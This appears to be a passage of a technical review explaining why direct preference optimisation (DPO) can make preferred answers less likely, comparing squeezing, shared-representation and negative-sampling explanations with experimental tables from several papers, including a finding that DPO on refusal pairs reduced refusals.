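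Ren later repeated the measurement after replacing the preferred answer's opening tokens with random words, and the total rose again. The model was giving more probability to its most likely next token even in contexts unlike anything in its training data. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good or even grammatical answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing concentration of probability makes repeated phrases more common.

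The rise shows that the distributions became more concentrated, but not why, since any training that makes a model more certain would have the same effect. Two further experiments varied conditions that should strengthen squeezing. In the first, models had zero, one or ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. More fine-tuning should concentrate the distribution and make the rejected answers less likely. As predicted, the tracked answers lost probability faster during DPO after more fine-tuning.

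In the second experiment, Ren and Sutherland made the rejected answers more likely before DPO began. They fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, a procedure they call "extend", and then ran DPO as usual. The likelihood of the other tracked answers fell more slowly than in a model fine-tuned only on preferred answers. The total for the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower.

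The table shows how often two judge models preferred the extended model's answers to those of the ordinary one, on 1,000 test questions.

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extended model started out slightly worse, as we would expect after training on rejected answers, but became better once DPO had lowered the probability of those answers. However, it had trained on twice as many answers, so the starting probability of the rejected ones was not the only difference. Both models still produced some degenerate text, which the comparison excluded, though Ren and Sutherland found it less common in the extended model. Ren also warns that this procedure could be unsafe if the rejected answers contain harmful material.

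### Why a pair of tokens should not squeeze

The mathematics so far describes a penalty acting alone, as in gradient ascent. DPO also pushes up a preferred answer, and if the two answers are single tokens following the same text, their negative phases cancel. Razin and colleagues raised this objection, and Ren and Sutherland accept it.

In the four-token example, suppose that the second token is preferred to the last, and that a step raises the second token's logit by 1 and lowers the last token's by 1. The probabilities become 0.337, 0.550, 0.101 and 0.012. This step doesn't cause squeezing, because the initially most likely token loses about a third of its probability and the preferred token gains.

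Ren replies that the cancellation weakens once the two answers diverge and no longer share a context. So in a long answer, the penalty on the rejected token acts more or less alone at many positions.

Ren also argues that upward and downward pushes accumulate differently. Upward pushes spread probability across many tokens, because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. Downward pushes also land on different tokens, but they all raise the probability of the same token, the one that was already most likely. One rejected answer has little effect on an unrelated preferred answer, but a dataset contains thousands of rejected answers, and their combined effect could outweigh the direct push in the preferred answer's favour.

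To test this, Ren trained a small bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Each token had a fixed, random embedding, and Ren trained only the final matrix. The preferred and rejected sequences were equally long, and Ren drew every token in them at random with equal probability. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the model's distributions flatter. When Ren added the rejected sequences with equal strength, the distributions became more peaked, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training.

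The experiment shows that pairing upward and downward pushes does not keep a distribution flat, but it does not show that squeezing is the cause. Training on random sequences should flatten the distributions anyway, since every token is equally common in the data. With both kinds of sequence, the upward and downward pushes on each token cancel on average, leaving random movement of the logits. Random movement alone also spreads logits apart and makes some tokens much more likely than others. A clearer test would compare the paired run with one that applied the same random movements without the reversed negative phase.

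The thesis therefore shows how squeezing could still occur in DPO. How strong it is depends on how much the contexts of the two answers overlap inside the network, and we cannot determine that from the simplified model because its embeddings are fixed.

### Computing the push from a less peaked distribution

If the reversed negative phase causes the damage, changing the optimiser might limit it without changing the loss. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapted sharpness-aware minimisation, which other researchers developed for ordinary supervised training, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters.

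For a penalty on token $y$, increasing the loss means partly undoing the step that training is about to take. The new gradient then comes from a distribution in which the leader is slightly less likely, so it raises the leader's logit by less. For small steps, the logits change by

$$\Delta s = \eta\left[(p - e_y) - \kappa\, H(p - e_y)\right], \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities, $e_y$ is 1 for the penalised token and 0 for the others, and $\kappa$ grows with the distance moved. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It also converts small changes in the logits into changes in probability, so the correction moves each logit back in proportion to the probability that its token was about to gain or lose.

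In the four-token example, penalising the last token with $\kappa = 1$, a value chosen to make the effect visible, leaves the most likely token with a probability of 0.554 instead of 0.579. The second token stays at 0.300 instead of falling to 0.285.

Luo and colleagues describe the same process through the residual, the difference $p - e_y$ between the model's probabilities and the label. When training makes a token more likely, the residual shrinks fastest in the directions of greatest curvature. When training makes a token less likely, the part of the residual along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is multiplied by about $1 + \eta\lambda$, so it grows fastest in the same directions. The correction reduces the multiplier to $1 + \eta(\lambda - \kappa\lambda^2)$. They prove that for small enough steps, the likeliest output never gains more than it would without the correction.

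Sharpness-aware minimisation normally requires a second pass through the whole network. Luo and colleagues apply the short move only to the final matrix, which adds 2–3% to training time. They tracked probabilities while training GPT-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With the correction, preferred answers became more likely, rejected ones fell more slowly and the model's most confident answers stopped gaining probability.

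The corrected models also gave better answers on most tests.

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, wins against preferred chat answers | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, wins against preferred Reddit summaries | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2B, harmful requests refused | 70.8% | 75.4% |

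Gemma had refused 72.3% of the harmful test requests before preference training, so ordinary DPO made it slightly less safe and the corrected version made it safer. The corrected version needs tuning, however. With the distance set to 100 times its best value, the Pythia model did worse than it did with ordinary DPO on all four comparisons, though one difference was negligible.

These scores are weaker evidence for squeezing than the tracked probabilities. Sharpness-aware minimisation often improves models trained with no penalties at all, probably because it finds solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Luo and colleagues found lower curvature in their final Mistral model too, so some of the improvement could have come from this effect rather than from reduced squeezing.

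### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

If squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, another remedy is to push such answers down less. DPO's own weight does this to some extent, because it shrinks as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that it shrinks too slowly. When the model already separates a pair with a confidence of 0.8 to 0.99, between 1% and 20% of the maximum push remains, even if the rejected answer is very unlikely. They added a weight that depends on the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, and trained a 72-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. It scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, compared with 71.1% for DPO. But they also changed the earlier fine-tuning stage and sampled most of the rejected answers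 from the model itself, so the gain can't be attributed to the weight alone.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested a similar weight with ordinary language models. Their loss multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a gate $g$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - g\,\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(\bar p - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when this mean is 0.20, 0.5 when it is 0.10 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the gate. A second version replaces the mean with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, uses a lower threshold, and never reduces the weight below 0.44.

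The table shows how training on Anthropic-HH changed the average log-probabilities of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The gap is the change for the preferred answer minus the change for the rejected one. Cal-DPO, an earlier method from other researchers, ties each answer's reward to a fixed target and has no gate.

| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
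| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| "Extend", then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gated DPO, mean | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +1.3 | −3.9 | 8.9 |

Under ordinary DPO, the total for the most likely tokens rose by 5.9 while everything else fell, the pattern Ren and Sutherland reported. Gating nearly stopped unrelated answers from becoming less likely. It also made preferred answers more likely, and did so in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets with the same settings.

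Their 2024 remedy worked less well in this model. Fine-tuning on the rejected answers first, to make them likelier at the start, reduced the drop in the probability of unrelated answers, as the squeezing account predicts. But the probability of the preferred answers fell as far as before.

The gate does not isolate the effect of squeezing either, because it changes two things at once. It weakens the downward push on the rejected answer, and it keeps the loss from improving much as that answer becomes even less likely. The overall weight on the pair therefore stays higher for longer, so the preferred answer keeps receiving a strong upward push. Cal-DPO's result shows that a term fixing the absolute level can make preferred answers more likely without a gate. The evidence that gating improves the answers themselves is weak. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons,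 but on only 30 prompts.

The problem's size also varied greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, preferred answers fell by 6.2 under ordinary DPO in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but by only 0.06 in a LLaMA model of the same size. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA's preferred answers became more likely without any gate. The softmax works the same way in both models, so the difference must come from the probabilities they start with or from how an update in one context changes the logits in another.

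## Explanation three: the two answers share representations

A language model produces every answer with the same parameters, so an update aimed at one answer also changes the probabilities of others. On this explanation, the preferred answer becomes less likely because lowering the probability of the rejected answer changes parameters that both answers share. If so, displacement should be worst when the model represents the two answers similarly. It should also occur when each answer is a single token, a case the squeezing effect cannot explain.

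### Free and shared parameters

If every token had its own free logit, a small DPO step would always make the preferred token more likely, as we saw under explanation one. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token never loses probability during training on a single pair of tokens if the prompt's hidden embedding stays fixed and only the final matrix is updated.

With shared parameters the preferred token has no such protection. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate and the weight on the pair. To first order, meaning for a small enough step, the two log-probabilities change by

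$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right).$$

The preferred answer loses probability when the inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement" and distinguish three cases:

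| Inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The gap between the two log-probabilities grows in every case, because it changes by $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$. In the last case the rejected answer becomes more likely, which could matter if that answer is unsafe.

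An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the preferred answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer. Similarity alone is not enough, because if the two gradients were identical, the step would be zero and neither probability would change. The earlier example, with energies $E^+ = \theta$ and $E^- = 3\theta$, meets both conditions, since the gradients point the same way and the wrong answer's is three times as long.

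### An example with a shared hidden embedding

Each token has a row in the final matrix, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of that row with the prompt's hidden embedding, plus a bias in this example. Suppose the possible answers are No, Never and Yes, and the training data marks No as preferred to Never. The unembeddings are (1, 1) for No, (2, 1) for Never and (−1, 1) for Yes, and the biases give starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Training changes only the hidden embedding.

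When both answers are single tokens, the normaliser's gradient cancels, so the DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0). Moving one unit in this direction lowers the logit of No by 1 and that of Never by 2, and raises that of Yes by 1.

| | No | Never | Yes | No divided by Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
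| Free logits, half a unit each way | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 5.4 |
| Hidden embedding, one unit | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 5.4 |

The last two rows have the same DPO loss because the ratio of No to Never is the same, but in the last row the model's most likely answer is now Yes. We can think of the first coordinate as strength of denial, on which Never scores 2, No scores 1 and Yes scores −1. Moving the model away from Never reduces the strength of denial, which also moves it away from No.

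The probability of No rises slightly before it falls. Initially, the gradient for No is its unembedding minus the average unembedding, which is (−0.1, 0), and the gradient for Never is (0.9, 0). Their inner product, −0.09, is less than the squared length of No's gradient, 0.01, so the first small step raises No. Its probability peaks at 0.604 after a step of about 0.14 and drops below 0.6 after about 0.26. If the starting probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the inner product would be 0.24, above the squared length of 0.04, and No would fall from the first step.

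Training the final matrix as well would work against this fall. In Razin and colleagues' formula, the final matrix always pushes the preferred token up, in proportion to the squared length of the hidden embedding, $\lVert h\rVert^2$. With starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the final matrix contributes $+0.6\lVert h\rVert^2$ and the hidden embedding contributes −0.2, so the probability of "No" would fall at first only if $\lVert h\rVert^2$ were below one third. Whether a real model shows displacement on a single pair of tokens therefore depends on the relative sizes of its embeddings and unembeddings, as well as on their directions.

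The same analysis identifies which tokens gain. Apart from a constant common to all tokens outside the pair, the log-probability of token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}),$$

where $W_z$ is the unembedding of $z$. A token's current probability does not enter this expression. Yes gained the most in the example although it started as the least likely of the three, whereas the squeezing effect favours the leader.

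When two answers have similar meanings, subtracting one's unembedding from the other's removes most of what they have in common. The difference can be nearly perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding. Since unembeddings represent aspects of meaning as directions, the tokens that gain probability may be unrelated to the preferred token or even opposite in meaning.

### Training on a single prompt

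Razin and colleagues tested this with one-token answers. They took prompts that give a statement and ask the model whether it agrees, and chose one preferred and one rejected token as the answers. In each run, they briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens in the ordinary way, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

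| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, a variant of No |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
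| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

The size of a fall in probability doesn't reliably indicate how harmful it is. The largest fall, in Llama 3, was harmless because the probability moved to tokens such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a space in front. The harmful shifts came from training a model to prefer one token over another with a similar meaning. For example, training OLMo to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

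These results rule out several other causes. Training used only one prompt, so no other example could interfere, and each answer was one token, so squeezing cannot account for the fall. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage, and with IPO, a preference loss that sets a finite target for the gap. Explanation one is still part of the account, because displacement could happen only if the loss left the absolute probabilities open. The model's geometry then determines which of the permitted solutions training approaches.

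### From single tokens to whole answers

An answer of many tokens has a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues extended the theory to such answers and found that the preferred answer's log-probability also depends on inner products between these embeddings. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. The coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

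$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the condition on the gradients, an inner product between the two answers minus the squared length for the preferred one. A higher score predicts a larger fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the dataset through the model and no training.

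The score depends on length as well as similarity. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length one, and the preferred and rejected answers had $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens, the score would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)$, which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Real embeddings are not identical, but more than 99% of the inner products that Razin and colleagues measured for Llama 3 on UltraFeedback were positive. In that setting, high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. A second version of the score corrects for length by dividing each sum of embeddings by the number of tokens in the answer.

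To test the original score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, picked five groups of 512 from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all three models, groups with higher scores had more displacement, without exception. Preferred answers became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups and much less likely in the highest-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other) and the inner product of the last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. Length may partly explain why the score did, since a longer rejected answer contributes more terms to the downward push.

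The theory behind the score simplifies by treating the hidden embedding of each context as a separate parameter that training can move freely. In a real network, the same layers compute all of these embeddings, so changing one changes others. The theory also assumes very small training steps and describes the direction of change at a single moment, not the outcome of a long run. It does not give a simple rule for which whole answers gain probability.

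Most of the results concern one preference pair at a time, but for datasets of single-token answers, Razin and colleagues also worked out how other pairs contribute. If another pair has a similar hidden embedding and its rejected answer is the first pair's preferred token, it makes that token less likely. A pair with a similar embedding can have the same effect even if it doesn't contain the token, provided the model currently gives that pair's preferred token a higher probability than its rejected one. Displacement can therefore spread between prompts that do not contradict each other.

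### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The most serious case that Razin and colleagues report involves safety training. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained as assistants, unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They sampled two answers per prompt from the model itself and labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a separate reward model chose between them.

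DPO on these pairs lowered the share of training prompts that Llama refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness, since the refusal was preferred in every pair where only one answer was a refusal.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the training resembled teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers had higher length-corrected CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training on either kind alone also reduced refusals.

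Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. The second kept all the pairs and added a supervised term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability. The third replaced the pairs with human-labelled answers from a range of other models. Filtering and the supervised term both prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the drop back.

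The supervised term helps because, with a coefficient $\lambda$, it adds $\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which is never negative, to the rate at which the preferred answer's log-probability changes. But it does not make the two answers less similar, and lowering the probability of one refusal still lowers the probability of other refusals that the term does not include. That may be why removing the pairs worked better.

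With the human-labelled answers, preferred responses became more likely and refusals did not drop. Those answers came from other models, while the harmful pairs came from the model itself. So in this experiment, a clear difference between the two answers mattered more than whether the model would have written them.

### Words that both answers share

To find the source of large inner products, Yuan and colleagues considered pairs of answers that differ in a single word, such as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". DPO raises the probability of "Positive" and lowers that of "Negative", as intended. But it also raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers its probability after "Negative". The two contexts are so similar that these updates largely act on the same parameters.

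Suppose the two contexts shared their logits completely, so that the pushes added. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.95 after "Positive" and 0.90 after "Negative", the upward push on its logit is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.10. The net push is downward, which lowers the probability of "sentiment" and therefore of the preferred answer. Yuan and colleagues proved that later shared words behave this way, assuming each is more likely in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Each additional shared word after the point of difference lowers the preferred answer's probability further.

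They tested this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. Training made the preferred answer more likely when it was the single word "Positive" or "Negative", less likely when "sentiment" was added, and less likely still when "sentiment based on my judgement" was added. The gradients of the two answers pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed, but in much more similar directions at the shared words, where some were almost identical.

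In these runs, however, the preferred answer became less likely even though the inner product had not crossed the threshold. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. The No and Never example shows how this can happen, since a full step makes No less likely although the condition predicts the opposite. Training on other prompts may also have contributed, because an answer that is right for one message in this dataset can be the rejected answer for another.

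Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a closer match in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. They tracked $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ while training a 500-million-parameter Qwen model. The quantity started positive and later turned negative, and the preferred answer's log-probability rose and then fell. The corresponding quantity for the rejected answer stayed negative, and that answer became steadily less likely. These results support the equations, but the equations follow from calculus and hold for small steps on one pair in any network. The explanation depends on what makes the inner product large in practice, and the evidence for that comes mainly from Razin and colleagues' score and the sentiment experiments.

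Yuan and colleagues' theorem predicts more displacement when the answers share more words, but edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. A likely reason is that the theorem describes answers that are identical except for one word. Two chat answers to the same question rarely match that closely, and the model can represent them similarly even when they use different words.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two changes to training. The first divides each answer's gradient by the gradient's norm before subtracting one from the other. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to $\lVert g_w\rVert(1 - \cos\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, and this is never negative. The second uses a mask that the model learns to compare the answers only at the words that distinguish them.

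### Using close pairs instead of discarding them

If similar answers cause displacement, developers could drop the pairs that contain them, as Razin and colleagues did. Two papers from 2026 argue that this wastes useful data. Both select pairs by a margin that takes little computation, and neither margin measures how similar the network's representations of the two answers are.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, use the gap between the two answers' quality ratings to decide how to train on each pair. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the results got worse as the gap got smaller. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, from largest to smallest. For the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5, it then uses ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. This last stage never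 trains the model to make an answer less likely, so it cannot cause displacement that way.

MixDPO won 14.4% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.4% for DPO. Fine-tuning on the close pairs also did better on this measure than leaving them out. On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO won 16.6%, against 20.4% for DPO. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to fine-tuning, cut MixDPO's AlpacaEval 2 score to 3.8%.

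Two answers with equal ratings can be entirely different texts, so these results are only indirect evidence about shared representations. The label is also more likely to be wrong when the ratings are close. A wrong label does little harm in fine-tuning if both answers are good, but in DPO it trains the model to make the better answer less likely.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, define close pairs by the reference model's probabilities. A pair counts as close if the log-probabilities of its two answers differ by at most 3. Their method, ComPO, first runs DPO on the other pairs and then learns from the close ones without following the gradient of a preference loss:

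1. It makes a small random change to the weights of the model's output layer.
2. It checks whether the change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Only a change that does both counts as a success.
3. After 1,600 or more such trials, it combines the results into one direction, towards the successful changes and away from the others.
4. It updates only the weights for which this direction is strongest, and skips the update if too few trials succeeded.

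The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. ComPO used only 100 close pairs.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without close pairs | Followed by ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Dropping the close pairs made almost no difference, and ComPO then improved all four models. Most results on other benchmarks were similar or better. The one clear exception was the instruction-tuned Mistral model, which fell from 14.4% to 10.5% on Arena-Hard. Chen and colleagues point out that its answers had become shorter and that Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

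They also checked individual pairs. In one run on Llama 3, the preferred answer's log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected answer's fell from −47.41 to −47.52. In the other runs they report, each answer's log-probability also moved in the intended direction or stayed the same. These changes are tiny, but they show that training on a close pair need not make both answers less likely if the update has to satisfy a condition on each.

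It is less clear whether ComPO's better scores come from avoiding displacement. With more trials per update, the instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 27.0% when ComPO followed DPO on all pairs, almost the same as the 27.1% it reached when DPO had left out the close pairs. If those pairs had done serious damage during DPO, leaving them out should have helped more. Chen and colleagues accept that a small likelihood gap is an imperfect sign of an ambiguous pair and suggest the CHES score may work better. Unrelated answers can be equally likely, and near-copies can differ by more than 3 in log-likelihood if one contains a rare word.

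## Explanation four: the rejected answers come from the wrong distribution

Maximum likelihood training pushes an output down in proportion to how often the model produces it. Preference training pushes down the rejected answers in its dataset, which another model may have written. According to this explanation, that mismatch causes the failures. Much of the downward push falls on answers the model would rarely write, while bad answers it has begun to favour aren't pushed down because they are missing from the data.

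### DPO as noise-contrastive estimation

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, make the link to energy-based training exact. They define a model

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\rho(y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\rho(y)}$$

where $\rho$ is the log-ratio, $\beta\rho$ is the reward that the trained model implies, and $\mu$ is a proposal distribution, meaning any source from which we can draw answers. They assume that the preferred answers are samples from $\pi^*$, the ideal model in the derivation of DPO. Fitting $p_\theta$ to those samples by maximum likelihood means minimising $-\beta\rho(y_w) + \log Z_\theta(x)$. The normaliser sums over every possible answer, so they estimate it:

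1. Draw $M$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ from $\mu$.
2. The normaliser is the average of $e^{\beta\rho}$ over answers from $\mu$. Ranking noise-contrastive estimation approximates it by the average over the $M$ samples and the preferred answer.
3. Put this estimate into the loss and drop the constant $\log(M+1)$, which gives
$$-\log\frac{e^{\beta\rho(y_w)}}{e^{\beta\rho(y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\beta\rho(y_i)}}.$$
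4. Set $M = 1$ and call the single sample $y_l$. The result is $-\log\sigma(\beta[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)])$, the DPO loss.

A rejected answer is therefore a one-sample estimate of the normaliser. The usual division by the noise probability cancels because $\mu$ is a factor of $p_\theta$. In Dai and Du's terms, the negative sampler is a weighted choice among the candidates. DPO has only two candidates, one of which is the preferred answer.

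Real preference data rarely meet the assumptions. Usually someone draws two answers from one source and raters pick the better one, so the preferred answer is not a sample from $\pi^*$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer $y_w$ with probability $e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w}+e^{r_l})$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two rewards. Noise-contrastive estimation leads to the same expression if preferred answers occur in proportion to $\mu e^{r}$, so the best fit on the answers in the data is the same despite the mismatch.

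The problem is more serious when preferred and rejected answers come from different sources. Suppose a stock phrase opens 60% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones but doesn't affect quality. The best fit then gives answers with the phrase an implied reward log 6 higher than answers without it, because the phrase helps identify the source.

The distribution $p_\theta$ also differs from the language model $\pi_\theta$ unless $\beta$ is 1 and $\mu$ is the reference model. With the reference model as $\mu$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that training has made 1,000 times as likely gets only about twice its original weight in $p_\theta$. Under the derivation, negatives at such settings should look much more like the reference model's answers than the current model's. The derivation therefore supports sampling rejected answers from the current model less directly than it may seem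 to.

### Choosing rejected answers by implied reward

If rejected answers serve to estimate the normaliser, the most useful ones are those that $p_\theta$ favours. Chen and colleagues propose a sampler that takes the preferred answer and several candidates from $\mu$, weights each by $e^{\beta\rho}$, and draws one at random according to the weights. This is one step of a Markov chain that starts at the preferred answer, as in contrastive divergence. If the sampler draws the preferred answer, the two phases cancel.

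The offline version, MC-PO, saves time by drawing from answers already stored for each prompt. The weights change with the model during training, so the same prompt can have different rejected answers at different stages. The online version, OnMC-PO, regenerates the answers from the current model at intervals. A larger model picks the best one as the preferred answer, and the sampler chooses the rejected answer from the rest.

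Chen and colleagues justify the online version by proving that the estimated gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is unbiased if the answer in the preferred position comes from $p_\theta$. But the positive phase requires that answer to come from $\pi^*$. Both conditions can hold only once the model has reached its target, so the proof covers only the negative phase.

They tested both versions on three models. The figures are win rates against GPT-4's answers, averaged over three runs, with Mistral Large as judge.

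| Starting model | Test | DPO | MC-PO | OnMC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1% | 30.9% | 30.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 42.0% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7% | 35.8% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 60.3% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2% | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9% | 76.7% | 77.7% |

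The gains were largest on Mistral but also least certain, because DPO's results there had standard deviations of 7 and 12 points. For the Instruct model, Chen and colleagues also ran DPO online with a randomly chosen rejected answer. This version matched OnMC-PO on AlpacaEval 2 at 72.6% but scored lower than it on Arena-Hard, at 73.3%. So on AlpacaEval 2, the gain came entirely from fresh answers rather than from the sampler.

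Other comparisons isolate the sampler's effect better. Always taking the candidate with the lowest weight gave worse and more variable models. Removing the highest-ranked candidates from the pool also lowered the scores, so the most useful negatives were fairly good answers. Using three rejected answers per prompt instead of one raised MC-PO's AlpacaEval 2 score for the second model from 35.8% to 37.4%. With random choice, the same change raised the score only from 33.7% to 34.4%. The sampler adds about 30% to training time.

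These results are hard to reconcile with the third explanation, which predicts the most displacement when the two answers are similar. But one of Chen and colleagues' tests fits that prediction. They corrupted a copy of each preferred answer by swapping two tokens. DPO produced a model that won 1.1% of comparisons when this copy was the rejected answer. When the copy was one of several candidates, the win rate was 29.0% with MC-PO and 23.6% with DPO using a randomly chosen candidate. Chen and colleagues suggest that their sampler avoids near-copies and favours answers that are hard to tell apart by meaning. It cannot do this at first, because every log-ratio starts at zero, so all candidates have equal weight.

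So a rejected answer can be a hard negative without being nearly identical to the preferred one. But win rates do not measure whether the preferred answers lost probability, so the sampler may have improved the model's answers without fixing displacement.

### Answers that nobody sampled

MC-PO still chooses rejected answers from a fixed pool, so the loss has no term for an answer outside the pool, however probable that answer becomes. Such an answer is like state 7 in the earlier example of seven states in a row, because short chains from the data never reached that state.

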